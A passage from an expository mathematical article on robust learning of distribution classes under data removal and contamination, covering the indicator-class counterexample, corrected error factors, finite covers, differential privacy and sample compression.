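We can make the last two terms as small as we like, so the error is at most η + ε. The best factor that holds for all learnable classes is therefore exactly 1 for the clean target. This requires an even larger sample. The method's bound grows roughly with the square root of the list's length, so n₂ is now on the order of 2^(n₁/2), which is finite but too large to be practical.

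By the triangle inequality, the same u is within 2η + ε of the observed target. Kale and colleagues' selection rule also gives 2η + ε for that target, with n₂ only on the order of n₁/ε². The factor on η cannot be below 1 here either, because q may be unlearnable, so the best factor for the observed target is between 1 and 2.

| | Clean target | Observed target |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ben-David and colleagues' theorem | 2 | 3 |
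| Same list, selection by Bousquet and colleagues | 1 | 2 |
| No learner can guarantee less for every learnable class | 1 | 1 |

### Which steps fail when data are removed

The selection step still works when records are only removed, because removal at level η also changes the probability of every event by at most η. If the list contained a good candidate, the learner would still find a distribution within 2η + ε of p.

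When data are removed, the list of candidates may not contain a good one. Every record in the sample was left by the same selective removal, so no subset is guaranteed to be an independent sample from p. A sample of m remaining records is distributed like a sample from p that happens to contain nothing from the removed part q. The probability of drawing such a sample from p is (1 − η)^m, or about 0.00003 for η = 0.1 and m = 100. A learner that fails on one clean sample in a hundred may therefore fail on every sample of this kind.

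The learner can undo an addition by trying all subsets of the sample, because the foreign records are in the sample and it has only finitely many subsets. To undo a removal, the learner would have to put the missing records back. On an infinite domain, those records could have been any of infinitely many, so the finite-list argument no longer applies.

When some values are missing from a sample drawn from a distribution, there is no finite set of possible repairs to try. In binary classification there is, because n examples have at most 2^n labellings. The learner of Hopkins and colleagues can try them all, so its list is finite however the labels were corrupted. This is why learning from perfect labels always extends to agnostic learning in classification.

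## Why can removing a little data make a learnable class unlearnable?

Trying every subset of a sample cannot recover records that are missing from it, and Ben-David and colleagues proved that no other method works in general either. They constructed a class of distributions that is easy to learn from clean data but impossible to learn, whatever error factor is allowed, once an adversary removes a tiny fraction of the data.

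For example, suppose 90% of the files in a hospital archive are identical blank forms, and 9% each show a single patient number, picked uniformly from the numbers the hospital has issued. The remaining 1% are copies of an index that lists all of those numbers. Anyone who draws files at random soon finds a copy of the index and then knows the whole distribution. If someone removes every copy of the index, each file reveals at most one number, and no matter how many files are drawn, the hospital may have issued far more numbers than those files show.

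### The class

The outcomes are pairs of whole numbers. Let A₁, A₂, A₃, ... be a list of all nonempty finite sets of whole numbers, and let g be an increasing function, never below g(t) = t, that grows faster than linearly. This means that g(t)/t eventually exceeds any bound, as it does for g(t) = t². Write D(x, y) for the distribution that always produces the pair (x, y), and U(B) for the uniform distribution on the set B. For every i and j, the class contains

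qᵢⱼ = (1 − 1/j) D(0, 0) + (1/j − 1/g(j)) U(Aᵢ × {2j + 1}) + (1/g(j)) D(i, 2j + 2).

All members of the class share the common point (0, 0). The middle term spreads its weight evenly over the pairs (a, 2j + 1) with a in Aᵢ. The pair (i, 2j + 2) is the indicator. No other member of the class can produce it, so it identifies both i and j.

For example, we can number each set by adding 2^i for every element i, so {1, 3, 4} has the number 2 + 8 + 16 = 26. With g(t) = t² and j = 10, the member for this set gives probability 0.9 to the common point, 0.03 to each of (1, 21), (3, 21) and (4, 21), and 0.01 to the indicator (26, 22).

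The proof requires members with arbitrarily rare indicators, which a sample of fixed size will usually miss. Missing them is harmless because, as j grows and the indicator becomes rarer, the member also gets closer to the common point D(0, 0), which the learner knows in advance.

### Learning it from clean data

The learner outputs qᵢⱼ if the sample contains the indicator (i, 2j + 2), and D(0, 0) otherwise. On clean data, the first output is exactly right and the second has error 1/j, the probability that qᵢⱼ gives to everything other than the common point.

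If 1/j ≤ ε, both answers are within ε of the truth, so the learner cannot fail. If 1/j > ε, it fails only when the indicator does not appear. In that case j is below 1/ε, so g(j) is at most g(1/ε), and each draw produces the indicator with probability at least 1/g(1/ε). The probability that n draws all miss it is at most

(1 − 1/g(1/ε))ⁿ ≤ e^(−n/g(1/ε)),

which is at most δ as soon as n ≥ g(1/ε) ln(1/δ).

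With g(t) = t², learning the class to accuracy ε = 0.1 with failure probability δ = 0.05 takes 300 draws. With a slower-growing function such as g(t) = t^1.1, it takes only 38. *A short note on learning discrete distributions* (Canonne, 2020) gives the number of draws required to estimate a coin's bias as on the order of log(1/δ)/ε². For small ε, the class with the slower function is therefore easier to learn than a coin's bias, so it does not become unlearnable after data is removed because it was barely learnable before.

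### Uniform distributions on unknown sets

Without the indicator, the learner samples from a distribution of the form

(1 − w) D(0, 0) + w U(A × {2j + 1}),

where A can be any finite set. Lechner and Ben-David (2023), in *Impossibility of Characterizing Distribution Learning*, proved a lemma about such distributions. Suppose A is a subset of {1, ..., 4k} and the learner has k draws. Then for at least one choice of A, its error is w/8 or more with probability at least 1/7.

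To prove this, we pick A at random among the subsets with 2k elements. The k draws reveal a set C of at most k elements of A. Every set of 2k elements that contains C had the same chance of producing this sample. We then pick a second set A′ at random among the sets of 2k elements whose intersection with A is exactly C. Since A′ also contains C, it is exactly as likely as A to be the true set, given the sample.

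The sets A and A′ share at most half their elements, so the two distributions are at least w/2 apart. By the triangle inequality, the learner's errors for the two add up to at least w/2, so its average error is at least w/4. The learner gains nothing by giving the common point a probability other than 1 − w, so we can assume that its error never exceeds w. Since the error lies between 0 and w and averages at least w/4, it is at least w/8 with probability at least 1/7.

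Larger sets make the bound much stronger. Let A be a random set of m numbers out of M, where m is much larger than the sample size n, and M is much larger than m. The sample then misses nearly all of A. Whatever the learner outputs, it gives the unseen part of A an average probability of at most m/M, while the true probability of that part is at least w(1 − n/m). The average error is therefore at least

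w(1 − n/m) − m/M,

which we can bring as close to w as we like. But w is also the error of D(0, 0), which a learner can output without looking at the data. For any fixed sample size, then, some sets A are so large that the sample is practically useless.

### Deleting the indicator

Deleting the indicator of qᵢⱼ removes a fraction η = 1/g(j) of the probability. The rest, after rescaling, has the form above, with

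w = (1/j − 1/g(j)) / (1 − 1/g(j)).

Suppose some learner achieved the error αη + ε under subtractive contamination. Choose ε = 1/g(j) and δ below 1/7. The learner would then have a fixed number of draws with which to reach an error of (α + 1)/g(j), whatever the set Aᵢ. The lemma rules this out if (α + 1)/g(j) is less than w/8, which is the case whenever

g(j) > 8(α + 2)j.

Because g grows faster than linearly, for every α there is some j that satisfies this condition. The class is therefore not subtractively α-robustly learnable for any α, even though it is learnable from clean data. Removal is a special case of general contamination, so the class is not agnostically learnable either. Ben-David and colleagues prove that a similar class is not learnable under contamination even if the learner knows η.

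With α = 3 and g(t) = t², the condition becomes j² > 40j, and j = 41 is the first value that meets it. The indicator has probability 1/1681, so the adversary removes about 0.06% of the data. The remaining weight on the unknown set is w = 1/42. The guarantee allows an error of 3η + ε = 4/1681, or about 0.0024, but the lemma forces an error of 1/336, or about 0.0030. With larger sets, the forced error rises to nearly 1/42, about ten times what the guarantee allows.

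| j | Share removed | Error allowed for α = 3 | Error forced by the lemma | Error forced with larger sets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1% | 0.040 | 0.011 | 0.091 |
| 41 | 0.06% | 0.0024 | 0.0030 | 0.024 |
| 100 | 0.01% | 0.0004 | 0.0012 | 0.0099 |
| 1,000 | 0.0001% | 0.000004 | 0.00012 | 0.0010 |

As the removed share shrinks, the forced errors in the table shrink too, but much more slowly. At j = 1,000, the error in the last column is about a thousand times the removed share. This ratio grows without limit, so no constant α can bound it.

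### How bad the failure is

In the example with g(t) = t², the learner that looks for the indicator still does reasonably well after removal. If η is less than half of 1/g(j), at least half of the indicator's probability remains. With 2g(1/ε) ln(1/δ) draws, the learner finds it whenever 1/j > ε, except with probability δ, and is then wrong by at most η. If η is larger than that, the learner may miss the indicator and output D(0, 0), which is wrong by at most η + 1/j. But j is then at least 1/√(2η), so in every case the error is at most

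η + √(2η) + ε.

For a loss of 0.01%, this is about 1.4% plus ε. The definition of robust learnability requires an error proportional to η, so an error proportional to √η does not qualify.

The same argument shows why g must grow faster than linearly. If g(j) were cj for some constant c, the learner could miss the indicator only when 1/j is at most 2cη. Its error would then be at most (2c + 1)η + ε, so the class would be robustly learnable.

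A faster-growing g lets the adversary do more harm. With g(t) = 2^t and j = 20, the adversary removes less than a millionth of the data and forces an error close to 5%. Learning from clean data then requires a larger sample, because g(1/ε) grows exponentially in 1/ε.

Still, for any learnable class, the achievable error tends to 0 as η does. The distribution of n observed draws is within nη of the distribution of n clean draws in total variation. If a clean-data learner needs n draws for accuracy ε and failure probability δ, and η is at most δ/n, it still comes within ε of the clean target with probability at least 1 − 2δ. The counterexample shows only that there is no general bound on how slowly the error shrinks.

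Adding data does not do comparable harm to this class. An adversary can plant false indicators, but a fraction 1 − η of the true indicator's probability always remains. The learner can list every member of the class whose indicator appears in the first part of its sample, add D(0, 0), and choose from the list with the minimum-distance rule. For this class, it does not need to try all subsets.

### Why classification is different

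In binary classification, learnability does imply agnostic learnability, so the same construction must fail there. In the analogous class, the i-th rule outputs yes on the set Aᵢ and on its own indicator, and no everywhere else. This class is not learnable even from perfect labels, because the standard definition requires the learner to succeed for every distribution of examples, including those in which the indicators never occur. On the remaining examples, the rules can label any finite set in every possible way, so the VC dimension is infinite.

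In distribution learning, by contrast, the clean distribution produces the indicator with probability 1/g(j), so a class can be learnable even when learning it depends on seeing a rare outcome.

In classification, one could also restrict the distributions of examples so that certain informative examples are sure to appear. Hopkins and colleagues proved that learnability still implies agnostic learnability in that setting. Their proof does not depend on uniform convergence, the property that in a large sample every rule in the class has nearly its true error rate. They illustrate this with a class from Benedek and Itai, in which examples are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and each rule answers yes either everywhere or only on a finite set.

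A single labelled example is enough to learn this class. The learner gives every point the label of that example. If the label is no, the learner is wrong only on a finite set, which has probability zero. Uniform convergence still fails, because when the true rule is yes everywhere, the rule that labels only the sampled points yes makes no mistakes on the sample but is wrong almost everywhere else.

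The equivalence still holds because the agnostic adversary in this setting can change only the labels, and the distribution of examples must stay within the permitted family. The adversary can mislabel an informative example but cannot remove it. The learner undoes the mislabelling by trying every labelling. In distribution learning, a subtractive adversary can remove the example itself.

The original proof of the equivalence, which relies on the VC dimension, has no counterpart for distributions either. Lechner and Ben-David devised their lemma to prove that no similar dimension exists for distribution learning. Suppose every learnable class had a whole number that determined an upper bound on its sample size for each ε and δ. There would then be only countably many such bounds, so some function h would eventually outgrow all of them.

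But there is a learnable class that needs more than h(k) draws for accuracy 1/k. For each k ≥ 8, it contains the distributions that put weight 8/k on a subset of {1, ..., 8(h(k) + 1)} and the rest on the common point. The bound on draws then follows from the lemma. The class is still learnable because, for any ε, all but finitely many members are within ε of the common point. Lechner and Ben-David (2024), in *Inherent limitations of dimensions for characterizing learnability of distribution classes*, add that their result does not rule out measures that set a separate condition for each level of accuracy.

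These classes also show that learning to a fixed accuracy is much weaker than learning to every accuracy. Once the indicators for a given j are gone, a learner can always achieve error w by outputting D(0, 0), but it cannot do appreciably better. In binary classification, by contrast, a learner that always does slightly better than guessing can be turned into one as accurate as we like.

### Why the domain must be infinite

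On a finite domain, the observed frequencies alone are enough to learn any distribution. Canonne gives a short proof, which applies Hoeffding's inequality to each of the 2^k events on a domain of k outcomes. With probability at least 1 − δ, no event's frequency exceeds its probability by more than ε if

n ≥ (k ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2ε²).

With ten outcomes, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, this takes about 2,300 draws. The proof assumes nothing about the distribution, so it still holds after any removal. The error is at most ε for the observed target and at most η + ε for the clean one.

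However, the bound grows with the domain, and on a large finite domain, removal can greatly increase the number of draws a learner needs. Suppose the sets Aᵢ contain only numbers up to a billion. As long as the indicator of a member with j = 41 and g(t) = t² is present, about 5,000 draws reveal it with probability 0.95. Once it is removed, the lemma applies with k equal to 250 million, so for some set, even that many draws leave an error of at least 0.0030 with probability at least 1/7.

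Bousquet and colleagues use a stricter definition of learnability for finite domains, because otherwise every class would qualify. They require the number of draws to grow no faster than a power of the logarithm of the domain size. The indicator class remains learnable under this definition even after removal. Each member has its own indicator, so the class has no more members than the domain has outcomes, and choosing from N candidates takes on the order of log N draws. A finite counterexample under this definition would need a different design.

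The size of the class matters as well as the size of the domain. Hypothesis selection makes every finite class robustly learnable, even on an infinite domain, so removing a little data can make a learnable class unlearnable only if the class contains infinitely many distributions.

### Is the class too contrived to matter?

The class is artificial. Lechner and colleagues, who later used it to study adversaries that see the sample, call their own problem "somewhat contrived". Nobody models real data with a point that encodes an arbitrary finite set, and the class is not evidence that removal is especially harmful to normal distributions or other commonly used families.

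A single counterexample, even an artificial one, refutes the claim that every learnable class is agnostically learnable. A guarantee against data removal therefore requires an assumption about the class beyond learnability.

The class is realistic in that archives often hold a few records that explain many others, like the copies of the index, and can easily lose them. It is less realistic in allowing the issued numbers to form any finite set. If the hospital numbered its patients consecutively from 1, the index would hardly matter, because the largest number among m numbered files would almost certainly be close to the last number issued. About ln(1/δ)/ε such files would be enough to learn their distribution to within ε. Losing the index is serious only because the numbers already seen give no information about the others.

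## Does a learner that withstands removal withstand every small change?

A learner that withstands removal may not withstand every small change, but the class it learns can always be learned under general contamination, where the adversary may add and remove data at once. Ben-David and colleagues proved that if a class is subtractively α-robustly learnable, it is also (2α + 4)-robustly learnable in this general model. General robustness implies subtractive robustness by definition, so the two properties are equivalent.

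The theorem is true as stated, but the published proof does not establish the factor 2α + 4 when α is above 1. A different selection step gives the smaller factor 2α + 2, which implies the theorem.

### Why the two guarantees do not simply combine

A class that withstands removal is learnable from clean data, and every learnable class withstands addition, so such a class has a learner for each kind of contamination. Any general change is a removal followed by an addition, but having a separate learner for each does not by itself show that the class withstands both together.

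But neither learner's guarantee applies to the resulting data. Let p be the member of C, c what is left of p after the removal, and o the result of adding foreign data to c. The guarantee against removal requires a sample from c alone, but the actual sample comes from o, which includes foreign data. The guarantee against addition allows foreign records only when the rest of the sample comes from a member of C, and c is usually not a member.

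The removal guarantee is not enough to let us apply the theorem about addition to the class of all possible remainders c. The theorem requires a class that is learnable to every accuracy, and the guarantee lets us learn the remainders only to within αη.

A learner that withstands removal can fail badly when very few records are foreign. The indicator class from the counterexample gives an example if we use the slow-growing function g(j) = 2j instead. Half of the weight outside the common point then lies on the indicator, so an adversary must remove a lot of data to hide it. The learner that outputs qᵢⱼ when it sees the indicator (i, 2j + 2), and D(0, 0) otherwise, has error at most 5η + ε after removal.

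Now let the true member have j = 10, and let one record in ten thousand be a false indicator belonging to a member with j = 1. In a sample of 100,000 records, the learner almost certainly finds both indicators, and its rule doesn't determine which one to use. The member with j = 1 gives the common point no probability and shares no outcome with the true member. If the learner outputs the member with j = 1, its error is 0.9999, although η is 0.0001.

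### The proof

Let p be a member of C at distance η from the sampled distribution o. (If no member is exactly the closest, one that is nearly as close will do, and ε absorbs the difference.) The overlap of o and p, rescaled to total probability 1, is the shared core c, and

o = (1 − η)c + ηa and p = (1 − η)c + ηr,

where a is the added part and r the missing part. When the hospital clerk refiled half the severe records as mild, the core had probabilities 0.556, 0.333 and 0.111, the added part was always mild, and the missing part was always severe.

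The second equation means that removal at level η turns p into c, and the first means that addition at level η turns c into o. The addition step matches the setting of the additive theorem, except that c takes the place of a member of the class.

The learner therefore proceeds as it would for additive contamination. It splits the sample in two, runs the removal-resistant learner L on every subset of the first part, and uses the second part to choose among the outputs. As before, the records from c in the first part are an independent sample from c, and they form one of the subsets. On that subset, L outputs with high probability a candidate h* with

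TV(h*, c) ≤ αη + ε′,

where ε′ is as small as we like. Adding the foreign part moves c by at most η, and so

TV(h*, o) ≤ (α + 1)η + ε′.

All that remains is to select a distribution that is not much worse than h*.

In the indicator example, many subsets contain the true indicator but not the false one, and L outputs the true member on these subsets. L outputs the wrong member on subsets with only the false indicator. The wrong member gives the false indicator a probability of one half, but that indicator makes up about one ten-thousandth of the second part, so the selection step can easily reject the wrong member.

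The learner does not restore the missing part r, which may be impossible to restore. It relies on L to come within αη of the core without r. For the class in the original counterexample, no L can do this for any fixed α.

The learner doesn't need to know η, because the guarantee for L holds at every level with the same sample size. Ben-David and colleagues make the first part at least four times as large as the sample L needs. Twice is enough apart from a term that depends only on ε and δ, because a bound of (2α + 2)η is trivial once η reaches one half. If the first part has n₁ draws, the minimum-distance rule needs about 6.2n₁/ε² in the second, plus a small term for δ. (The formula printed in the proof is smaller because it lacks the constant 162 found in the additive proof. This affects only the sample size.)

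### Checking the factor

The minimum-distance rule has an error of at most three times the distance of the best candidate. Since h* is within (α + 1)η of o, up to ε′, this gives

TV(ĥ, o) ≤ 3(α + 1)η + ε

for the output ĥ. The factor 3α + 3 is larger than 2α + 4 whenever α is above 1.

Ben-David and colleagues use the same rule but bound its error less directly. They move repeatedly between o, the core and the observed frequencies, and each move can add η to the bound. Without the terms in ε, their bound accumulates as follows.

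| Step in the proof | Adds | Correct total | Printed total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Go from o to h* and back, leaving the gap between ĥ and o on the Yatracos sets | 2α + 2 | 2α + 2 | 2α + 2 |
| Go from o to the core, then to the frequencies | 2 | 2α + 4 | 2α + 4 |
| Replace ĥ by h*, whose score is at least as high | 0 | 2α + 4 | 2α + 4 |
| Go from the frequencies back to the core | 1 | 2α + 5 | 2α + 3 |
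| Go from the core back to o | 1 | 2α + 6 | 2α + 4 |
| Add the distance between h* and o | α + 1 | 3α + 7 | 2α + 4, plus this distance |

In the fourth step, the proof adds η to 2(α + 2)η and gets (2α + 3)η instead of (2α + 5)η. More importantly, the proof ends with the bound (2α + 4)η + ε plus the distance between h* and o, but the theorem omits that distance, which can be as large as (α + 1)η. In the 2023 conference version, Ben-David and colleagues state the result for a learner that knows η, and the proof ends with the same extra term.

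Correcting the argument's addition and including its last term gives 3α + 7. Most of the excess over 3α + 3 comes from comparing the second part of the sample with the core, since the two can differ by η on any event. Comparing the second part with o, the distribution it was drawn from, leaves only sampling error.

A better selection step repairs the theorem. The method of Bousquet and colleagues, whose output u need not come from the list, has factor 2 instead of 3 and gives

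TV(u, o) ≤ 2(α + 1)η + ε.

This is below the theorem's bound for every α. On countable domains, the method of Kale and colleagues achieves it with a second part on the order of n₁/ε² draws.

| Bound | Factor | α = 1 | α = 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Theorem as stated | 2α + 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Published proof, with all terms counted | 3α + 7 | 10 | 16 |
| Minimum-distance rule, compared directly with o | 3α + 3 | 6 | 12 |
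| Selection with factor 2 and unrestricted output | 2α + 2 | 4 | 8 |

For α = 3, the guarantee with factor 8 is nontrivial when o is within 1/8 of the class. With the minimum-distance rule, o must be within 1/12 of the class.

The factor 2α + 2 also holds for the clean target, without the usual extra 1. The candidate h* is within αη of the core, up to ε′, and the core is within η of p. The selection method makes u at least as close to h* as o is, so both u and p are within (α + 1)η of h*, up to arbitrarily small terms.

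### Missing data cost more than foreign data

These factors treat the added and missing parts as equally large. In practice, one may be much larger than the other. Suppose the adversary first removes a fraction η₁ of p and then adds foreign data at level η₂. The candidate h* is within αη₁ + ε′ of the core, and the addition moves the core by at most η₂. Selection with factor 2 then gives

TV(u, o) ≤ 2αη₁ + 2η₂ + ε.

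The factor α multiplies only the removed share. With α = 10, removing 1% of the data and then adding 10% leaves an error of at most 0.4 + ε. The distance between o and p can be as large as 0.1 here, and multiplying it by 2α + 2 = 22 would give a bound of 2.2, which is trivial because the error is never more than 1.

If the adversary only adds data, η₁ is zero and the bound becomes 2η₂ + ε. This is the best known bound for additive contamination and the observed target. The same learner achieves it without knowing whether any data are missing.

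It is unclear how much of the factor 2α + 2 is necessary. Chan and colleagues' lower bound shows that no factor below 2 works for every class under general contamination, even if the classes have only two members. But on a finite domain, the observed frequencies alone give an error of at most ε in all three models, so the construction can give a much larger factor than necessary.

Bousquet and colleagues asked in 2019 whether every class that is learnable under general contamination with some factor is also learnable with factor 2. If so, α would disappear from the general bound. They had settled this for finite classes but left it open for infinite ones, even those whose Yatracos sets have finite VC dimension, for which the minimum-distance rule achieves factor 3.

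### How the four notions are related

The factors in this table are for the observed target, and α is whatever factor the class has in the first column.

| A class that is learnable | is also learnable | with error factor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| from clean data | under addition | 3 with the minimum-distance rule, 2 with the better selection step |
| under addition | from clean data | none needed, since η = 0 |
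| under removal | under general contamination | 2α + 4 as stated, 2α + 2 with the better selection step |
| under general contamination | under removal | α |
| under removal or general contamination | from clean data | none needed, since η = 0 |
| under removal or general contamination | under addition | 2, however large α is |
| from clean data or under addition | not always under removal or general contamination | no finite factor works for every class |

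Realizable learnability is therefore equivalent to additively robust learnability, and subtractively robust learnability is equivalent to general learnability. The second pair is strictly stronger, because the indicator class with a faster-growing g satisfies only the first. A class is agnostically learnable if it has a learner that withstands removal.

The positive results in the table assume an oblivious adversary. Lechner and colleagues showed that the implication in the first row fails when the adversary can see the sample first.

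## Which properties of a class ensure that it can be learned after removal?

A class that can be learned from clean data may not be learnable after removal, so a guarantee needs a stronger assumption. It is enough that, for any desired accuracy, some finite set of distributions approximates every distribution in the class to that accuracy. This condition is equivalent to learnability under the strictest form of differential privacy. Sample compression and learnability under the weaker form of differential privacy are not enough, because the indicator class from the counterexample satisfies both.

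### Finite covers

Chen and colleagues had already shown how to learn totally bounded classes from data with foreign records. A class is totally bounded if it has a γ-cover for every γ > 0, which is a finite list of distributions such that every member of the class is within γ of some distribution on the list.

These lists protect against removal too. If o is the sampled distribution, some candidate in the cover is within TV(o, C) + γ of it. Selection with factor 3 then gives an error of at most

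3(TV(o, C) + γ) + ε/2,

which is 3 TV(o, C) + ε for γ = ε/6. The class is therefore 3-robustly learnable under general contamination, and so also under removal. The learner writes down the list before it sees any data, so missing records cannot spoil the list.

For example, the class of normal distributions with variance 1 and means between −100 and 100 has a cover with γ = 0.01 that consists of 4,000 candidates with means 0.05 apart. For ε = 0.06 and δ = 0.01, selection takes about 47,000 draws.

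The indicator class has no γ-cover for any γ below 1/2. Its members with j = 1 include infinitely many distributions, no two of which share an outcome, so no candidate can be closer than 1/2 to two of them.

A finite cover is not necessary. The normal distributions with variance 1 and arbitrary means have no finite cover, but their Yatracos sets are half-lines. A large sample gives accurate estimates of the probabilities of all half-lines at once, so the minimum-distance rule works even with infinitely many candidates. For any countable class whose Yatracos sets have finite VC dimension d, the rule needs on the order of (d + ln(1/δ))/ε² draws.

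A finite cover also does not imply a finite VC dimension. Lechner and Ben-David built a class that needs more draws than a given function allows. The class has finite covers because all but finitely many of its members are close to the common point, but its Yatracos sets shatter arbitrarily large sets. A class can therefore need very many draws and still be learnable after removal.

| Class | Finite cover at every accuracy | Yatracos sets of finite VC dimension | Learnable after removal |
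| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normals, variance 1, means from −100 to 100 | yes | yes | yes |
| Normals, variance 1, any mean | no | yes | yes |
| Lechner and Ben-David's class | yes | no | yes |
| Indicator class | no | no | no |

A class with neither property can also be learned after removal, as the union of the classes in the second and third rows shows. A learner for the union runs a robust learner for each class on one part of the sample and uses the other part to choose between the two outputs.

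### Pure differential privacy

A hospital that publishes an estimate of its patients' distribution may want to guarantee that no single file has much influence on the result. Differential privacy makes this precise. A randomized algorithm A is (κ, λ)-differentially private if, for any two samples S and S′ that differ in one record and any set B of possible outputs,

P[A(S) ∈ B] ≤ e^κ · P[A(S′) ∈ B] + λ.

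The usual symbols for κ and λ are ε and δ. Privacy is pure if λ = 0 and approximate if λ is positive. In practice λ must be much smaller than 1/n, because otherwise the definition would permit an algorithm that publishes a randomly chosen patient's file. A class is privately learnable if a private learner can reach every level of accuracy for all values of the privacy parameters.

Ben-David and colleagues proved that every class learnable under pure privacy is 3-robustly learnable under general contamination. The proof shows that such a class must have finite covers.

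Suppose C contains M distributions p₁, ..., p_M that are pairwise more than 2ε apart, and a purely private learner comes within ε of the truth from n draws with probability at least 0.9. Let Bᵢ be the set of distributions within ε of pᵢ. These sets do not overlap. On a sample from pᵢ, the output falls in Bᵢ with probability at least 0.9. We can turn any sample into any other by changing at most n records, and each change alters the probability of Bᵢ by a factor of at most e^κ. On one fixed sample, the output therefore falls in Bᵢ with probability at least 0.9e^(−κn), and this holds for every i. These M probabilities add up to at most 1, so

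M ≤ (10/9)e^(κn).

Let S be a largest set of members of C that are pairwise more than 2ε apart. Every other member of C is within 2ε of some member of S, since otherwise we could add it to S. S is therefore a 2ε-cover of C, and the logarithm of its size is at most κn + 0.11. Selecting from this cover takes on the order of (κn + ln(1/δ))/ε² draws.

The proof uses privacy only to show that the cover is finite, and the robust learner never runs the private learner. Privacy directly gives only weak protection against contamination, because changing a fraction η of the n records can multiply the private learner's output probabilities by e^(κηn), which grows with n.

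Bun, Kamath and colleagues showed in *Private Hypothesis Selection* (2019) that finite covers are also sufficient for pure privacy. Their selection rule scores each candidate by the smallest number of records that must change for it to lose a pairwise comparison. Changing one record alters a score by at most 1. The rule then picks a candidate at random, with probabilities that grow exponentially with the score. For N candidates it needs on the order of (ln N)/ε² + (ln N)/(εκ) draws, and its factor can be made as close to 3 as desired. A class is therefore learnable with pure privacy exactly when it has a finite cover at every accuracy, which excludes the normal distributions with arbitrary means. Ben-David and colleagues add that the robust learner can itself be made purely private by using a later private rule with factor 3.

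### Sample compression

Sample compression is a way to prove that a class is learnable. An encoder is given the distribution q and a sample from it. It sends a few of the sample points, and possibly a few extra bits, to a decoder whose only other information is the class. With probability at least 2/3, the decoder must output a distribution within ε of q. A class has a compression scheme if, for each ε, this can be done for every q in the class with the same limits on the size of the sample and the message.

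A learner has no encoder, but it can run the decoder on every message the encoder might have sent and use fresh data to select among the outputs. If a message consists of τ of the n sample points and t extra bits, there are at most about n^τ · 2^t possible messages.

The indicator class needs only a one-point message. The encoder sends the indicator (i, 2j + 2) if it is in the sample, and nothing otherwise. The decoder then gives the same answer as the clean-data learner, so about 1.1g(1/ε) draws are enough to succeed with probability 2/3. For g(t) = t² and ε = 0.1, that is 110 draws.

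A robust compression scheme must also handle samples from a distribution o outside the class, with error at most α · TV(o, C) + ε. Trying every possible message would turn such a scheme into an agnostic learner, so Ben-David and colleagues conclude that the indicator class has no robust scheme for any α.

After the removal, the encoder still has all the information, including the set Aᵢ, but cannot fit Aᵢ into the message. If Aᵢ can be any half of M numbers, the number of possible sets grows exponentially with M, while the number of messages grows only like M^τ. In classification, by contrast, a compression scheme for perfect labels implies one for arbitrary labels.

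### Approximate differential privacy

Under pure privacy, an output with zero probability on one sample has zero probability on every sample. So a learner that can output any of infinitely many indicators must give each one positive probability on every sample, even those in which it does not occur. Approximate privacy does not impose this requirement.

A stable histogram adds random noise to the count of each value in the sample and publishes only the noisy counts that exceed a threshold. It never publishes a value that is absent from the sample. A value that occurs only because one record was changed has a count of 1, and the threshold is high enough that such a count is published with probability at most λ. The published frequencies can all be accurate at once, even on an infinite domain.

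In 2023, Ben-David and colleagues used such a histogram to learn the indicator class privately. Their learner estimates every frequency to within 1/(4g(1/ε)) and treats an indicator as present if its estimate is at least 1/(2g(1/ε)). An indicator that does not occur never reaches this threshold, while one with probability at least 1/g(1/ε) almost certainly does in a large sample. The rest of the argument is the same as without privacy, and the learner still needs on the order of g(1/ε) draws for fixed δ and privacy parameters.

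### Every learnable class is approximately privately learnable

In October 2026, Afzali, Ashtiani and colleagues proved in *Actually, All Learnable Distribution Classes Are Privately Learnable* that every class learnable from clean data, including the indicator class, is also learnable under approximate privacy. Hassan Ashtiani had conjectured this in 2022. Two of the paper's authors independently obtained the proof for countable domains by prompting the language model GPT-5.6 Sol, and an internal Gemini model produced a similar algorithm.

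Approximate private learnability is therefore just learnability. That it does not protect against removal now follows directly from the counterexample, without the histogram.

The private learner uses an ordinary learner L in four steps.

1. Split the sample into blocks and run L on each.
2. From each output, draw a synthetic sample of ℓ values, using the same random numbers for all the blocks.
3. Privately publish the synthetic sample that occurs most often.
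4. Run L on the published sample.

One person's record affects only one block, and so only one vote in the third step. The difficulty is that L's outputs are close to each other but rarely identical, and independent samples from them would almost never match.

Shared random numbers can make samples from nearby distributions usually coincide. Suppose the outputs have densities on an interval. We throw points at random into a rectangle that contains the graphs of all the densities, and for each density take the horizontal position of the first point below its graph. This position is a draw from the corresponding distribution. If two distributions are at distance t, the regions under their densities have an intersection of area 1 − t and a union of area 1 + t. The first point in the union also lies in the intersection with probability (1 − t)/(1 + t), so the two draws differ with probability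 at most 2t. If we repeat this with fresh points to draw ℓ values from each distribution, the two samples differ with probability at most 2ℓt. At distance 0.001, samples of 100 values are identical with probability at least 80%.

If L's error is well below 1/ℓ on most blocks, most of the synthetic samples are identical. A sample drawn from the true distribution p with the same random numbers would very probably match them, so the published sample behaves almost like ℓ real draws from p. For κ = 1 and λ = 10⁻⁶, the winning sample needs a lead of about 55 votes. If L needs on the order of 1/ε² draws, the private learner needs on the order of 1/ε⁴, ignoring factors that depend on δ and the privacy parameters.

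The earlier paper *Not All Learnable Distribution Classes are Privately Learnable* (Bun, Kamath and colleagues, 2024) seems to contradict the theorem. It constructs a class that is learnable to a certain fixed error but not privately learnable to the same error. Each member of the class describes d coins with unknown biases. With a small probability w, a draw shows one toss of every coin. Otherwise it shows one toss of one randomly chosen coin, together with the coin's number. The class contains such distributions for every d ≥ 2.

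The target error is 2w. The complete rows of tosses have total weight w, so the learner can ignore errors in their joint distribution and only needs to estimate the biases to within w on average. On the order of 1/w³ draws are enough, however many coins there are, because each complete row gives information about every coin. The number of draws a private learner needs grows at least like √d for d coins, so no finite number works for the whole class.

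But for errors well below w, the joint distribution of the rows matters, and even a learner without privacy needs more draws as d grows. The class is therefore not learnable in the usual sense, which requires a learner to reach every accuracy. The method of Afzali and colleagues relies on this requirement because it runs L at a much finer accuracy than the target.

In classification, private learning is harder than non-private learning. According to *Nearly Linear Private Learning of Littlestone Classes* (2026), a class of yes-or-no rules is learnable under approximate privacy exactly when its Littlestone dimension is finite. This dimension is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best learner that predicts labels one at a time, and it can be infinite even when the VC dimension is finite. The method with synthetic samples fails in classification because a learned rule assigns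 labels but does not describe how the examples are distributed.

### Private learning from contaminated data

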